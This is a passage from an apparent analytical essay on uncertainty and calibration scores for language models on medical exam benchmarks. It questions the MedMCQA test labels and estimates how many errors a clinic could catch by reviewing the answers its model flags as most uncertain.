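On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, nearly every method gave a flat calibration curve, meaning that accuracy hardly rose with confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point to the dataset's characteristics but don't say which ones. The most likely explanation is that the answer labels are invalid.

All six models scored between 23% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet on MedQA, which also tests professional medical knowledge, Qwen3 14B scored 83% and EXAONE Deep 32B scored 67%. Both probably know at least some of the material in another country's medical exams.

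The researchers took their labels from the answer field of the MedMCQA test split. SourcePulse's *medmcqa by medmcqa*, a summary of the dataset's documentation, explains that the maintainers withhold the test answers and that users must submit predictions for scoring. The evaluation toolkit described in EvalScope's *med mcqa* uses the validation split instead. If the answer field in the test split holds only a placeholder, a model would match it about a quarter of the time, regardless of its ability. Nobody appears to have confirmed that the field holds a placeholder, but this would fit both the accuracy and the curves.

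With such labels, even a perfect uncertainty score would have an AUROC of about 0.5, because the labels would be unrelated to whether the answers were right. Calibration would also look very poor. An estimator that correctly gave 70% confidence to a model that was right 70% of the time would appear 44 percentage points too confident if the labels matched only 26% of answers. Averaged over six datasets, that error alone would add 0.07 to the ECE, about half of the best reported value.

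If MedMCQA contributed an AUROC of 0.5, ETTIN's average over the other five datasets would be

$$\frac{6\times0.672-0.5}{5}=0.71.$$

The benchmark would then have no usable medical test, and its headline figures would make the estimators look worse than they are. Anyone using it should recompute the results without MedMCQA, or with the validation questions instead.

### A clinic that can review one answer in five

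Even so, 0.67 is a reasonable figure for planning, since many scores do no better on new data. Suppose a clinic's model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and its staff review the 200 with the highest uncertainty scores. Assume they correct every error they review, and that scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread.

An AUROC of 0.67 then means that the average wrong answer scores higher than the average right one by

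$$d=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.67)=0.62$$

standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The cut-off $t$, measured in standard deviations above the average right answer, has to select 20% of all answers:

$$0.9\,[1-\Phi(t)]+0.1\,[1-\Phi(t-0.62)]=0.20.$$

This gives $t=0.92$. The share of wrong answers above the cut-off is $1-\Phi(0.92-0.62)=0.38$, so the staff catch 38 of the 100 errors. If they picked 200 answers at random, they would catch about 20 errors.

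The other 62 errors are among the 800 answers that go out unchecked, so those answers have an error rate of 7.7%, compared with 10% without a score. To catch 90 of the 100 errors, the clinic would have to review about 760 answers.

The table shows the same calculation for other values. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of roughly 0.85 with the better models on the clinical exams.

| AUROC | Errors caught out of 100 | Errors caught out of 300 |
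|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 20 | 60 |
| 0.67 | 38 | 99 |
| 0.85 | 66 | 150 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100 | 200 |

The number of errors caught also depends on the shape of the score distributions, which AUROC doesn't determine. If 34% of the errors scored above every correct answer and the rest were mixed in at random, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but the clinic would catch about 45 of the 100 errors. If instead 34% of the correct answers scored below every error and the rest were mixed in at random, the AUROC would be the same, but the clinic would catch about 29. A clinic should therefore measure the share of errors caught at its own review capacity.

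Reviewers also miss errors. If they noticed only 80% of the errors in front of them, the 38 would fall to about 30. The calculation also treats a wrong drug dose and a wrong date as equally serious. At this level of discrimination, the score can help staff decide where to spend limited review time, but it does not justify leaving dangerous kinds of answer unchecked.

### Exams and real use

The writer of an exam question has already selected the relevant facts, listed the options and made sure that one is best. A clinician's question may omit a crucial test result or have several acceptable answers, and uncertainty scores did much worse on general questions of that kind. Exam questions are also public, so a model may have memorized some of the answers.

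Averages over an exam can also hide problems with particular patients. *Calibrated?* reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts both the accuracy of medical answers and models' confidence in them. A confidence cut-off that works on average across a clinic's patients might still miss more errors for some groups than for others.

The two large comparisons graded answers without experts. Testoni and Calixto used answer keys, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues combined string matching with a language model as judge. Checking a multiple-choice letter against a key doesn't show whether the explanation would mislead a doctor or whether a wrong answer would harm anyone.

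Records of real use could answer those questions if experts graded a random sample of answers, including ones the score would not have flagged. Testoni and Calixto suggest having clinicians assess the questions flagged as uncertain. That would show how many reviews were worthwhile, but it would miss errors in the unflagged answers. If 10% of answers are wrong, grading 1,000 random answers would measure an AUROC of 0.67 with a standard error of about 0.03. If 2% are wrong, the same precision would take roughly 5,000 answers, because precision depends mostly on the number of errors in the sample. Lawyers could grade contract reviews and accountants could grade financial analyses in the same way.
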